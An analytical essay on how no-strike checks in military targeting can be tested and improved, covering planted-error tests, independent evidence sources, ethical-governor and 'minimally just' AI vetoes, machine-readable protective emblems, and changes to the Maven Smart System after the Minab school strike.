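Two wars can have the same overall success rate even when the no-strike check catches very different shares of planners' errors. In one imaginary war, planners mistakenly place one target on an embassy, and the check misses it. In another, they mistakenly place ten targets on protected sites, and the check catches nine. If each war has about 900 targets and ends with one strike on an embassy, the success rate is 99.9 percent in both, but the check caught none of the errors in the first war and 90 percent in the second.

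A check's power is the number of wrong strikes it stopped divided by the number that reached it. For Yugoslavia, the public record supplies only one clear case, the embassy, which the check missed. Officials said that cross-checks had led them to drop other targets, but not whether those targets had been misidentified or were too close to something protected. One miss is very weak evidence of how well the check worked, because even a check that caught 90 percent of errors would have a 10 percent chance of missing any given one.

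Hamre applied the figure only to geolocation, not to the no-strike system. His mistake-free total is not proof that a later system is safe. A command could go years without hitting an embassy because its planners were careful, because few embassies were near its targets, or because its check worked well, and no one could tell which from the total alone.

### Measuring a check with planted errors

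A command can test the check without waiting for real mistakes by planting artificial ones and counting how many it catches, much as airport inspectors send dummy weapons through security. The test has to take place in an exercise, with no live weapons and with a separate team that can stop it.

The testers would mix ordinary target folders with false ones whose coordinates fall on hospitals, schools or embassies, then send them all through the normal process without telling the reviewers which were false. For each false folder, they would record whether the program produced a warning, whether someone read it and whether the strike was stopped. Counting the warnings on ordinary folders would also give the false alarm rate.

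The choice of protected sites largely determines what the test can show. If testers took the sites from the no-strike list, they would always get a perfect score for the first condition, because every site would already be on the list. The test would never include a place like the school in Minab. Testers should instead start with sites that people have recently confirmed on the ground, then check whether the list includes them.

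The three strikes suggest several errors to plant:

- **A moved site.** The testers choose an embassy or clinic that has recently changed address and propose its new building as a target.
- **A change of use.** They propose a former military building that now houses a school.
- **A change of aim.** They give a crew in a simulator the right coordinates, then lead it by a vague description to a hospital nearby.
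- **A lost update.** They add a hospital to the list after the aircraft has loaded its copy, and see whether the new record reaches the crew.

The number of planted errors also affects how precisely a test can measure the check's catch rate. If the check caught 15 out of 20, the 95 percent confidence interval for its true catch rate would run from 53 to 89 percent. With 155 out of 200, the interval would narrow to 71 to 83 percent. If it caught 300 out of 300, the testers could be about 95 percent confident that it would miss fewer than one in a hundred errors of the same kinds.

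A check that catches moved embassies may still miss a school on an old base, so the testers should report results separately for each kind of error. They would also need to watch for reviewers who become unusually careful because they suspect a test. Running small, unannounced tests during ordinary exercises would reduce this problem.

The first two conditions are much easier to measure. Someone could visit a random sample of hospitals, schools and embassies in a city and compare their locations with the list. If 12 out of 100 were missing or in the wrong place, a program that relied on the list alone could catch at most about 88 percent of strikes aimed at such sites.

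### What developers have published

Palantir, a data company whose software the US military uses for targeting, has built a tool called the Collateral Concern Check Framework. A Palantir engineer told Air & Space Forces Magazine that it searches for schools, hospitals, housing and other civilian sites near a proposed target. The customer chooses the search distance and how many times to run the check. The tool always searches the no-strike list, and customers can add other sources because the list may be out of date.

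Palantir's *Target Workbench* (2023), a product sheet for the company's wider targeting application, describes warnings about how old the intelligence is, a record of changes to each target and links to the no-strike list. These features address several of the weaknesses in the three strikes, but the sheet is sales material and gives no test results. The magazine article gives no figures for how many planted or real errors the Collateral Concern Check has caught, or how many false warnings it produces.

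The article does mention that an Air Force squadron in Nevada tested a different tool in June 2025, an AI that makes recommendations to teams attacking targets at short notice. Its stated aims were to reduce the teams' mental load and speed up their work. A tool could do both and still fail to identify a hospital that was not in its data.

No armed force or company appears to have published a test of how well matching software catches protected sites that someone has proposed as targets. Some results may be classified, and a command would have good reason to hide which errors get through. It could still publish overall catch and false alarm rates without naming the sites or describing the failures. Those rates would mean little without the match distance and data used, because customers choose both.

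Repeated checks are useful, but less so than simple multiplication suggests. If one check stops 77 percent of wrong strikes, two independent checks would stop 95 percent. Two checks against the same list are not independent, because a hospital missing from the list is missing both times. If each of the five conditions has a 95 percent chance of being met, and only the last three vary between checks, a second check raises the total to 88 percent. More checks could not raise it above 90 percent, because in the remaining cases the list would lack the site or give the wrong position.

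## Checks that use evidence from outside the list

A second check against the same list repeats the list's mistakes. To catch an outdated record, staff need evidence gathered separately, such as a recent photograph, a public map, a red cross on a roof or a signal from the site. This evidence is less useful the more often it is wrong about the same places as the record.

### Why the second source must be separate

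Suppose that 2 percent of the records behind a target list are stale, and that a separate source misses one in ten of those cases. The chance that a target has an undetected stale record is then 0.02 × 0.10 = 0.002, or 0.2 percent. Among 10,000 targets, 20 errors would go undetected instead of 200. If the second source relies on the same records, it misses every stale one, and all 200 errors would remain. These numbers, like the others in this section's calculations, are illustrative.

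The second number is the source's miss rate among stale records, which can be very different from its overall error rate. A map could be right about 98 percent of buildings and still catch none of the database's errors, if the 2 percent it gets wrong include every building the database gets wrong.

Many sources fall between these extremes. A map publisher might survey some buildings and copy the rest from official data. The table assumes that the source misses every stale record it has copied and one in ten of the others.

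| Share of entries copied from the record | Errors that get through | Per 10,000 targets |
|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 0.2% | 20 |
| A quarter | 0.65% | 65 |
| Half | 1.1% | 110 |
| All | 2% | 200 |

Even a quarter is enough to more than triple the number of errors. The fault in the location check before the Belgrade strike was copying, since reviewers compared the target's data sheet with a database entry that relied on the same identification. Sources can also share an error without copying. If nobody reports that an embassy has moved, two agencies with separate files can both have the old address.

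One way to deal with copied information is to group similar sources before counting them. *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (Devitt, Scholz and colleagues, 2021) describes a method called TIDY, which groups sources by features such as nationality, organisation and location, on the assumption that similar sources tend to send similar reports. TIDY then samples from different groups and gives less weight to sources that have been unreliable before. Ten reports from one ministry would therefore count for less than three from a charity, a journalist and a satellite company. The method can still count the same information twice if the journalist got the story from the charity.

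### Arkin's ethical governor

In the late 2000s Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, and his colleagues designed a program to veto unlawful attacks by an autonomous weapon. They called it an ethical governor, after the device that keeps a steam engine within safe limits. Researchers generally consider it the first working example of ethical reasoning in a machine, according to the survey *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018).

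The program receives a proposed attack, data from the weapon's sensors, outside intelligence and a stored set of rules. It then works in four steps:

1. It turns the data into short statements, such as "the target is near a medical facility."
2. It compares these statements with prohibitions from the laws of war and the mission's rules of engagement. If any prohibition applies, it blocks the attack and reports which one.
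3. It looks for a rule that requires an attack on this kind of target. If there is none, the weapon does not fire.
4. It searches the available weapons and release points for the combination that would do the least harm to others while still destroying the target. If every option would do too much harm, it blocks the attack.

Arkin's team tested the program on a simulated drone. In one scenario, the drone found enemy soldiers gathered in a cemetery, and the program blocked the attack because the rules protected cultural sites. In another, an enemy convoy had stopped between a hospital, an apartment building and a taxi. The program found a release point that would spare both buildings from a 500-pound bomb, though the bomb might have killed people in the taxi.

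The simulator already had the cemetery and hospital on its map. A real governor would need an equally good map of protected sites, correct identification of the target, and a realistic estimate of how certain that identification was. Arkin's team acknowledged assuming that accurate identification would eventually be possible. *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) objects that even people struggle to tell fighters from civilians when the fighters wear no uniforms, and asks how anyone could ensure that the robot classified them correctly.

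The governor would have allowed the Belgrade strike, because no database available in 1999 placed an embassy near the target. In Minab it would have treated the school as part of a naval base. It might have done better in Kunduz, even without the no-strike list. The same coordinates had led the gunship's sensors to two different places, and a program that treated this discrepancy as uncertainty could have held fire until someone resolved it. The program would have had to ignore the ground controller's assurance that the target was correct.

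Arkin and a colleague later rebuilt the governor for healthcare, where it monitors how a patient with Parkinson's disease and a caregiver treat each other. *Mechanical Conscience* (2026) lists other systems derived from the governor, including a program that simulates the results of possible actions before choosing one, and newer designs that combine machine learning with explicit rules. Researchers have also used formal verification, which proves mathematically that a program has certain properties. Such a proof could show that a governor always blocks an attack when its data places a hospital nearby, but not that the data is right. No armed force appears to have announced fitting such a governor to a weapon in service.

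### "Minimally just" AI

Galliott and Scholz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, proposed a more modest veto, a "minimally just" AI (MinAI) that would recognise things a weapon must not attack, such as protective emblems and people surrendering, and block fire. It would never decide that an attack was justified. They contrasted it with a "maximally just" machine, which would also have to judge when killing was permissible or required, a much harder problem.

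Scholz later described early trials with Devitt and other colleagues. The trials applied Faster R-CNN to video. This standard image-recognition program draws a box around each object it finds and labels it. If a box labelled "red cross" lay inside one labelled "tent," the software could classify the tent as medical. The program detected the markings on tents and trucks at a mobile military hospital. Two Australian companies also tested it on people surrendering, including one with a white flag and two with their hands up and a rifle lying apart from them.

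These trials show that the software can recognise clear examples. Devitt and colleagues publish pictures of successful detections but no error rates, so readers cannot tell how often the software would miss a dusty or half-hidden emblem.

The weapon fires only if the operator and the machine both classify the target as unprotected, so a protected site is attacked only when both miss it. If operators miss 20 percent of protected sites and the machine misses 30 percent of those, the combined failure rate is 6 percent. But if operators miss sites mainly because it is dark, and darkness makes the machine miss 95 percent of the same sites, the combined rate is 19 percent, hardly better than the operators alone.

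Kunduz was close to the second case. The hospital had no emblem that an aircrew could readily see at night, so there was little for the software to recognise. Devitt and colleagues write that the hospital displayed a red crescent, but this is probably wrong, given what Central Command and MSF said about the building's markings. Software trained on MSF's logo might have recognised the charity's flags in daylight, but probably not through the crew's infrared sensor.

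The proposal fits the other two strikes even less well. Embassies and ordinary schools do not normally carry a red cross, and the Belgrade embassy had no distinctive appearance from above. A program that recognised buildings by their shape might have classified it as an office, which would have matched the planners' mistaken belief. Galliott and Scholz's proposal covers protected locations as well as symbols, but the software would have to get those locations from a list.

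An enemy could also misuse the emblem by painting a red cross on a tank. Devitt and colleagues reply that software should recognise the tank's outline and compare the sighting with other evidence, such as satellite images of troops nearby. They also suggest new laws against deceiving such systems. The outline would help with a tank, but a command post in an ordinary house can look exactly like a clinic. A commander would then need other intelligence to override the veto. If the override were easy, it could also lead to attacks on real clinics.

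### Emblems that machines can read

One remedy for painted crosses that infrared cameras can't detect is a marking that more kinds of sensor can. *A next generation protective emblem* proposes an emblem that works across several frequencies, with software to recognise it and encryption to confirm that the signal is genuine. Such an emblem on the roof in Kunduz might have let the crew identify the hospital even without the no-strike list. This would have required both the emblem on the building and equipment on the aircraft to read it, and neither was in place that night.

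An earlier version of the proposal, *A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem* (2023), discusses misuse in more detail. People can photograph a painted red cross on an ammunition store and report it. If a drone turns away from a target because of an electronic signal, its operators may never find out, especially if the drone's connection is poor. Even if they do, they may be unable to tell whether the site deserved protection. An army that suspects frequent cheating has a reason to switch the feature off.

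Authentication would partly address this objection, because an enemy could not make a valid emblem if only an authorised body could issue one. But someone could still move a genuine emblem from a clinic to a barracks. Linking each emblem to a registered position would expose the move, although a mobile hospital would have to register again whenever it moved. Weapons could also record each veto and send the record once they reconnected, so investigators could look for patterns of abuse.

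The digital emblem of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) sounds similar, but it marks computers and other digital assets that the laws of war protect from cyber-attack, such as a hospital's servers. It is meant to warn hackers rather than pilots, and it does not mark buildings, so it would not have changed any of the three strikes. Even if an aircraft's computer could read the emblem on a hospital's server, it would get a network address, which may be of little use for locating the patients.

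*Oblivious Digital Tokens* (2025) describes two existing designs for digital emblems and predicts more. One, the Authenticated Digital Emblem, verifies emblems with digital certificates and places them in ordinary internet traffic, including the domain name system, which translates website names into network addresses, and TLS, the protocol that secures web connections. The paper proposes a third approach, in which a device generates a fresh proof of its protected status instead of displaying a fixed emblem. This addresses a misuse that concerns the ICRC, in which a state routes its own cyber operations through a computer with the emblem.

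The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, has a working group on digital emblems. A common standard would let attackers' software look for the emblem the same way everywhere. It is unclear whether the group had finished a standard by late 2026.

### Signals sent by the site

A hospital could also report its own position continually. Devitt and colleagues propose a network called PAUSE, in which charities, civilians and armed forces would share warnings of danger and the locations of protected sites and people in need of help. It would use Whiteflag, an open protocol with standard messages for these purposes. Its examples of sites to mark include hospitals and schools. A clinic that fears an attack can encrypt its messages so that only chosen recipients can read them.

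Whiteflag stores messages on a blockchain, a shared record that is very hard to alter. This would help investigators establish what an armed force had received and when, but it would not ensure that the information reached an aircraft or stayed correct. If an embassy moved without sending a new message, the record would still show its old address.

Whiteflag had reached level 5 of 9 on a technical readiness scale in testing, meaning the technology worked but still needed operational trials. The US Agency for International Development (USAID) was leading work on a similar system that armed forces could import data from over their own data links. The US government dismantled USAID in 2025.

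In Kunduz, MSF had already given its coordinates to the right headquarters, so a better reporting network would only have repeated a step that had already worked. A beacon on the hospital roof could have signaled a receiver on the gunship directly, without relying on the headquarters or the satellite link that failed. A beacon might also have protected the Belgrade embassy, although a diplomatic mission may not want to broadcast its position during an air war. The school in Minab was in a country that the United States was about to attack, so its staff had no obvious reason to think they should send anything to American planners. A check for places like that has to use information that people publish for other reasons.

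### Public maps and recent images

After the Minab strike, some targeting experts suggested checking proposed targets against public services such as Google Maps, according to The Decoder. Software would collect what public sources showed within each target's outline. If a map showed a school where the target database had a naval building, an analyst would have to explain the difference before the strike went ahead.

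The school in Minab would have been a good candidate for this check. Air Force Times cites a Reuters investigation that found the school had its own website and was active on social media. A search for schools in Minab that didn't start from the American target record could have found it. The software would still have had to match the school's name to the right building. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) puts the school fewer than 100 yards from the naval installation, so a slightly misplaced map marker could have appeared to label part of the base.

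Comparing satellite images provides a second kind of evidence. Software lines up an old image with a new one and highlights changes, such as a wall or an entrance. Semafor notes that reviewers who had outdated information and did not make this comparison would have had little reason to doubt that the area was military. The new wall and separate entrance in Minab showed that someone had separated the building from the base. Although they did not prove that it was a school, they should have prompted a search for its new use.

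This method misses changes inside a building and flags harmless changes, such as a wall a base has built for its own purposes. Photographs and public maps are therefore more useful together. An image can cast doubt on a building's recorded use even if the maps are out of date, and a map can identify a clinic that looks like a warehouse in a photograph.

In Belgrade, a public map with the embassy's new address would have exposed the error. More photographs would have added little, because the building looked like a plausible target in those that planners already had. Since the CIA's maps were inconsistent about the embassy, a program that searched all of them and reported the conflict would have been much more useful than one that accepted the first result.

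In Kunduz, a public map could have helped only if it showed the hospital and either the crew had a copy aboard or someone checked it for them. The software would also have had to check the building in the gunship's sights, not the controller's coordinates.

### False labels and false alarms

Anyone can put false information on some public maps. An army could label a missile depot as a school, or a hostile user could delete a real school, and these require different safeguards.

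Commanders can guard against deletions from public maps by letting public data add protection but never remove it. A school that disappears from a map then keeps whatever protection the no-strike list gives it. A school that appeared only on the map would still be at risk, so the software should keep older copies of the map and flag the deletion.

If someone adds a fake school to public data, the entry should lead to a review of the site rather than permanent protection. An analyst can look for evidence that is hard to fake, such as years of photographs, exam results and posts by different parents. A school label that appeared last week beside a missile depot is less trustworthy. Reviewing fakes takes time, and an enemy could create thousands of them to slow an attack. But an analyst who ignored all public data because of this risk would miss evidence like the Minab school's website, which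 existed before the war and was easy to find.

Honest mistakes also produce false alarms. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 target records are stale, that each public source catches 90 percent of them, and that each wrongly contradicts 5 percent of the correct records. With two independent sources, the result depends on the rule for issuing a warning:

| When the software warns | Stale records caught | False warnings |
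|---|---:|---:|
| One source contradicts the record | 18 | 49 |
| Either of two sources contradicts it | About 20 | About 96 |
| Both sources contradict it | About 16 | About 2 |

In the first row, staff use only one source. Requiring two sources to agree nearly eliminates false warnings, but about four stale records get through. For a fixed building that poses no immediate threat, the extra work in the second row is sensible, because a wrong strike can kill a school full of children, while a false warning usually leads only to a short review. At ten minutes each, the roughly 115 warnings in that row would take about 19 hours to review, which several analysts could finish in a morning.

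These figures hold only if errors in the two sources are independent. If both maps use data bought from the same company, requiring them to agree catches almost no additional errors.

### The changes to the Maven Smart System

The US military has reportedly begun using some of these methods in the Maven Smart System, its main software for AI-assisted targeting. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* traces the system to Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir took over as the main industry partner. The software combines satellite images, drone video, radar and intercepted signals in one interface.

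In September 2026 The Yeshiva World, summarising reporting by Bloomberg, described dozens of changes that Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir had made since the strike on Minab. The software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag anomalies and inconsistencies, and help analysts determine whether a building has a military or civilian use. Staff have added more public information to the process and tightened the procedures for reviewing and refreshing planned targets before commanders authorise a strike.

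If the new features work as described, they directly address the error in Minab, because the software should flag a conflict between a military record and a school's website. They would help less in a case like Kunduz unless the software also tracked where an aircraft was aiming. In a case like Belgrade, their usefulness would depend on whether any of the added sources had the embassy's new address.

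Maven cannot correct outdated information in the military's authoritative databases. This restriction is sensible, because a program that could rewrite records might copy a false map label into the official data or delete the entry for a real hospital. But an outdated entry stays in the database after Maven flags it, and someone who uses the database through other software may never see the warning, much as commanders never saw the analyst's note about the school. To reduce this risk, each flag could automatically create a change request for the organisation responsible for the record.

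Pentagon officials also say that Maven does not select or remove targets on its own and that commanders make the final decision. Commanders can therefore ignore a warning. The Yeshiva World reports that some defence officials and outside experts still fear that outdated intelligence could cause deadly mistakes. The article doesn't give the number of stale records the new features have found or false warnings they produce.

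*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for Airwars and The Intercept, examined the first use of Project Maven's AI in American strikes in Somalia and found no evidence that the AI had reduced harm to civilians. According to its headline, harm increased after the technology arrived. That alone does not show that the software caused the increase, since the pace and type of strikes can change at the same time. The investigation also concerns much older tools than those of 2026. But Maven's backers cannot cite Somalia as proof that using AI in targeting protects civilians. The 2026 features need their own test, using records that investigators already know to be wrong.
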